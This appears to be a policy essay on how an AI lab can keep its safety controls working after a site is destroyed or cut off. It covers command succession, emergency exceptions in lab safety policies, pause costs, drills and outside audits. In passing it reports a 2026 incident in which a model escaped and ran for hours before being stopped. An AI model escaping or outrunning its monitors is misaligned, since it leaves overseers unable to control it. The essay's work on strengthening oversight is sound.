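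A network break can cause a split-brain problem among managers, in which two people each believe they are in charge. The lab can number commanders the way it numbers leases. Each handover raises the number by one, and staff obey the order with the highest number. This fails if two isolated groups each appoint a commander with the same number. The lab can therefore name five leaders in advance and let a group restart systems only if it can reach at least three of them, which two isolated groups can't both do. A smaller group can still stop systems, because if both groups do so, the lab loses some service but the orders don't conflict.

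Authority should never pass to anyone at a site that may have been seized, however senior, because captors may be dictating that person's orders. Software can also imitate a voice convincingly, so an order by phone needs a second proof of identity, such as a code from a device the caller carries. At least one communication channel should work without the lab's network or logins, such as satellite phones with a printed list of numbers.

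### Exceptions for emergencies and competitors

Anthropic's first safety policy, from September 2023, said the company could imagine "a substantial loosening of these restrictions" in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it would probably cause an imminent global catastrophe, in a situation where AI could help with the defense. Anthropic would loosen them only in consultation with governments, and would make its case publicly as far as possible. A footnote added that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to be dangerous.

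Version 3.4 has no such emergency passage, but its ordinary rules now depend partly on competitors. The duty to delay that applies when Anthropic alone has a highly capable model lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If a missile destroyed Anthropic's largest site and Anthropic lost its lead as a result, the policy would no longer require this delay, just when its safeguards were most likely to be damaged. The policy does include some protection against abuse: if a comparison with rivals plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, must approve the Risk Report behind it.

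In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objects that the clauses don't cover the most likely situation, in which a strong rival has worse safety measures and Anthropic has no significant lead. thezvi presumes that the company would carry on. A lab recovering from an attack could easily be in that position.

OpenAI's 2025 framework lets it lower its safeguards in a given area if a rival develops or releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. Its safeguards must remain more protective than the rival's, and it must share information to support that claim. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared.

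If two labs both followed the requirement to stay more protective than the rival, they could not drive each other's protections down, because the less protective lab would not be allowed to lower its own any further. But the requirement would still let a careful lab lower its protections most of the way to a careless rival's level.

None of these clauses mentions an attack on the lab itself. The argument for adding one assumes that the careful lab's position benefits everyone. If an attack slows that lab while its rivals continue, its own safety rules may slow it further, and a careless company or government may build the most powerful AI first. Amodei opposes stopping AI development entirely, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build the most powerful AI first. A lab might also need to relax a rule to protect people, for example to help defenders fix a flaw that attackers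 are using against hospitals.

However, people would invoke the exception when their judgment was worst, because they would be tired and frightened and their company's survival might depend on the answer. A lab that can't tell whether its own site is burning or captured is also unlikely to confirm rigorously what a rival has done. An exception that applies under attack would reward attackers, who could get the lab to remove its own filters by destroying a building.

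The competitive argument for an exception is stronger when the exception would save more time. Skipping a one-day evaluation saves about 1% of a three-month lead. Rebuilding a lost monitoring system could take weeks, which makes the argument stronger, but a lab can avoid that wait by keeping a second monitor ready. A competitor exception would therefore mainly help labs that had failed to prepare, and they would be using it to excuse that failure. There is a better case for a narrow exception that directly protects people.

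### A model from nuclear power

US nuclear regulations contain an exception of this kind. Each reactor's license includes technical specifications, which set limits on how the plant may run. Since 1983, 10 CFR 50.54(x) has let a plant take reasonable action that departs from them in an emergency, if two conditions hold:

- the action is immediately needed to protect public health and safety
- no action within the rules that would give adequate or equivalent protection is immediately apparent

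Under 10 CFR 50.54(y), at least a licensed senior operator must approve the departure before it happens. Senior operators work at the plant, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission examines and licenses them individually. The plant must report a departure from its technical specifications to the commission as soon as practical and within an hour.

| Exception | What allows it | Who decides | Would losing a site be enough? |
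|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Reckless AI development elsewhere makes a global catastrophe imminent | Anthropic, in consultation with governments | No |
| OpenAI, 2025 | A rival has a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | The chief executive or a designated person | No |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and the trust | Yes, if it ended the lead |
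| US nuclear rule | The public needs immediate protection and no adequate lawful action is apparent | A licensed senior operator, at minimum | Only if the public was in danger |

The nuclear rule does not count the plant's revenue or its competitors as reasons. It also gives the decision to someone on site who knows the equipment and could lose a license over it. AI staff have no equivalent license, so a lab copying the rule would have to rely on its own employees without a regulator's independent check on their competence.

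AI labs also need the exception less than reactor operators do. Fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down, so operators may have to break a rule to keep it cool. Stopping a model is usually safe. A lab applying the nuclear conditions would therefore rarely qualify, because switching the model off is nearly always an adequate action within the rules. It might qualify if people's safety depended on the model, but the limited service for critical users already covers most such cases.

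A lab could adopt the nuclear wording with three changes. It could require the three approvals listed earlier for relaxing a safeguard, since an AI lab usually has more time than a reactor operator. It could limit the exception to named users or tasks, so that helping a hospital's defenders doesn't remove filters for everyone else. It could also report each use to a government contact within an hour, even where the law doesn't require it.

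### What a pause costs

Resistance to pausing comes largely from the losses it would cause, and the evidence on their size is mixed. Amodei called Anthropic's pretraining delay of at least six weeks "very substantial". *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him arguing that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead.

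The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, produced a much smaller estimate. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that the group's model gave a median effect of only 2 to 3 days on the arrival of dangerous capabilities, or about 5–7% of the delay. The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. It also wants a far longer slowdown, so it has some reason to stress how little this one achieves.

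The two figures measure different things. Amodei compared the delay with the gap between companies, while the group estimated when dangerous capabilities would arrive. The estimate is small because Anthropic's other research and development continued. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company might use the time for later stages of training, which it would have done anyway. If so, the delay set Anthropic back even less than it seemed to.

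Lifland estimates a larger effect if Anthropic consistently waited 14 days before using each new model for AI research. This would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all office work by about four weeks. A shorter pause can therefore slow progress more if it interrupts the work that produces improvements.

The 2-to-3-day figure is evidence that a lab can postpone one large run with little effect on its overall progress, but it doesn't show that losing a site would do little harm. If the example lab lost site A, it would lose 60% of its chips, including those its researchers use for experiments, and it could not choose the date. The estimate also leaves out lost revenue. But time spent on safety would be a small part of the total delay. If replacing A took six weeks, spending one more day on a full evaluation would add about 2%.

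OpenAI's 2026 pauses give an idea of how much delay labs can tolerate. In August it paused reinforcement learning aimed at deployment for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September it suspended more work after a model escaped. OpenAI chose to make these pauses, and its data centers were intact.

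A lab can make pausing easier by arranging its finances and contracts in advance. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could support a pause in training while its partners kept access to existing models. thezvi complains that version 3.0 of the policy dropped the arrangements for keeping that ability. A lab needs a cash reserve, and it also needs customer contracts that let it stop a model for safety reasons without a penalty. Without those contract terms, the officers deciding whether to resume will know that the lab is in breach for every hour they wait.

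### Learning from Google and Meta

Google began its disaster recovery tests, known as DiRT, in 2006. Kripa Krishnan, who ran the program, described it in *Weathering the Unexpected* (2012) as an annual, company-wide exercise lasting several days. It tests people and paperwork as well as machines. In one exercise, a data center running on backup generators needed more diesel. The staff could not find the procedure for emergency spending, a problem that a test of the generators would not have revealed, so they found a colleague willing to put a six-figure bill on a personal credit card.

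Meta, then called Facebook, went further by regularly moving all live traffic out of a working data center and then restoring it. *Maelstrom* (2018), by Veeraraghavan and colleagues, describes the software that does this, which moves users to other sites in an order that respects what each service depends on. By 2018 the company had been using Maelstrom for more than four years and had relied on it in over 100 data center outages.

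Draining a site is a limited rehearsal because the site stays healthy and reachable while its traffic leaves. It doesn't test whether a cut-off site stops by itself or whether data disappears with it. Facebook also ran "storm" drills that took whole regions offline. After its October 2021 outage, the company credited them with helping it restore services without overloading its systems. But it had never simulated losing its backbone network, which is what happened in that outage. Yandex had practiced running without one of its six data centers, but then lost all or part of three in four days.

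Anthropic and OpenAI have promised fewer drills over time. In 2023 Anthropic committed to testing its internal safety procedures, including pausing training, but version 3.4 of its policy has no equivalent promise. OpenAI's 2025 framework reduced the priority of safety drills in favor of continuously testing its safeguards for weaknesses. Such testing is valuable for checking whether a working filter can withstand an attack, but it doesn't check whether staff can get the filter running again after a fire, as a drill would.

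### From a tabletop exercise to a live network cut

The example lab could start with a tabletop discussion and work up to cutting off a whole site. It would move to the next exercise only after passing the previous one. It would base the pass marks on limits it has already set itself.

| Exercise | What the lab does | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Tabletop | Leaders talk through a silent site B while the organizer removes people and tools one by one | The right deputy takes over within 10 minutes, and the plan never relies on a missing tool |
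| Stop drill | Each person with authority to pause stops a small group of servers | All the servers stop within 10 minutes of the alarm |
| Restoration | Staff rebuild the monitor at C from backups | It works within 12 hours, with no gap in the logs |
| Drain | The lab moves B's customers to C | No answer goes out without a filter result |
| Small network cut | The lab isolates one group of servers at B | Agents pause within 5 minutes and ordinary service stops within 35 |
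| Whole-site cut | The lab isolates B without warning most staff | All the marks above, and B doesn't rejoin without approval |

The lab should time each part of the response separately. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the central system behind the company's 35-second halt. The system is also built to stop output if it fails. But the 35 seconds start at the decision to intervene. In the September escape, detection took up to 15 minutes, acknowledgment 3 minutes, and stopping the run about 150 minutes. A lab that measured only the time from decision to halt could report a fast response even if a model had run unsupervised for hours.

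A rehearsal should count as passed only if models that require filters send no unfiltered answers. The lab should compare the number of answers sent with the number of filter results, because counting only the errors the filters reported would miss requests that never reached them.

A single successful drill is weak evidence that a procedure is reliable. Even if it works in 10 independent drills out of 10, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. To show that the rate is below 5%, the lab needs 59 successes in a row, which takes a little over a year of weekly drills. A lab can practice stopping a few servers that often, but not cutting off a whole site, so most of the evidence about reliability has to come from small drills. Large drills are better for finding unknown dependencies.

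### The dangers of drills

A drill can cause the disaster it is meant to prepare for. Facebook's 2021 outage began with a routine command to check network capacity. The lab needs a way to cancel each exercise without relying on the network it cuts. Someone with no stake in the result should have the authority to cancel, and could stand next to the switch to do so.

Running the drill at night can reduce the harm to customers. If the lab cut off B during the day, C could serve less than a third of the demand. If demand at night falls to 30% of the daytime level, or 9,600 chips' worth of answers, C could meet it, because it can supply 9,901 chips' worth with the efficient filters. A night drill would not test how the lab handles overload, so the lab needs a separate test for that, using artificial requests. Critical users should know about any drill that could affect them and have their fallback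 ready.

The lab should never test its plan by switching off a safeguard on a model that is serving customers. It can instead cut the connection and check that the model stops. To test a missing filter, it can use a weak model that would be harmless without one. Restoration drills put capable models on newly built machines, so those machines should have no route to the internet.

An intruder who knows the date of an exercise could act while staff assume that every alarm is part of the drill, so the lab should keep the schedule secret and agree on a code word that means "this is real". The small team running the exercise should also keep watching an independent monitor. The lab should still tell the host provider's security staff beforehand, so that guards don't mistake an engineer unplugging a cable for a saboteur.

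When drills are graded, managers who expect a bonus for a clean result may choose an easy night, bring in extra staff or postpone a risky test. The lab should vary who is on duty and reward teams for the faults they find. It should also run some exercises without its own AI tools, because engineers who normally use the lab's model to diagnose problems may lose it along with the site.

### What an outside reviewer could check

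About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to review only whether it followed the policy's main procedures. Such a reviewer could confirm that a lab held its drills without judging whether they were any good. Amodei reports that Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have roughly the same access as employees. These evaluators could attend a drill and see the results before anyone edits them.

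A reviewer with that access could verify several things directly:

- whether deputies answer when the reviewer calls them at an hour of the reviewer's choosing
- when a cut-off site stopped, by comparing its own logs with the network provider's records
- how many answers had no filter result, by sampling the raw records
- who approved each restart, and whether the safeguards were working at that time
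- whether the lab fixed the faults from the last drill, by repeating the part that failed

The reviewer should choose the site and the week for at least one exercise a year, within limits that protect critical users. The lab can publish the pass marks and results without revealing the monitor's location or the deputies' names.

No reviewer can confirm how executives would behave in a war, so the best available evidence is how they have handled smaller emergencies. A reviewer could compare the lapses Anthropic discloses in its Risk Reports with the system's record of every safeguard staff relaxed, how long each change lasted, and whether anyone refused to approve it.
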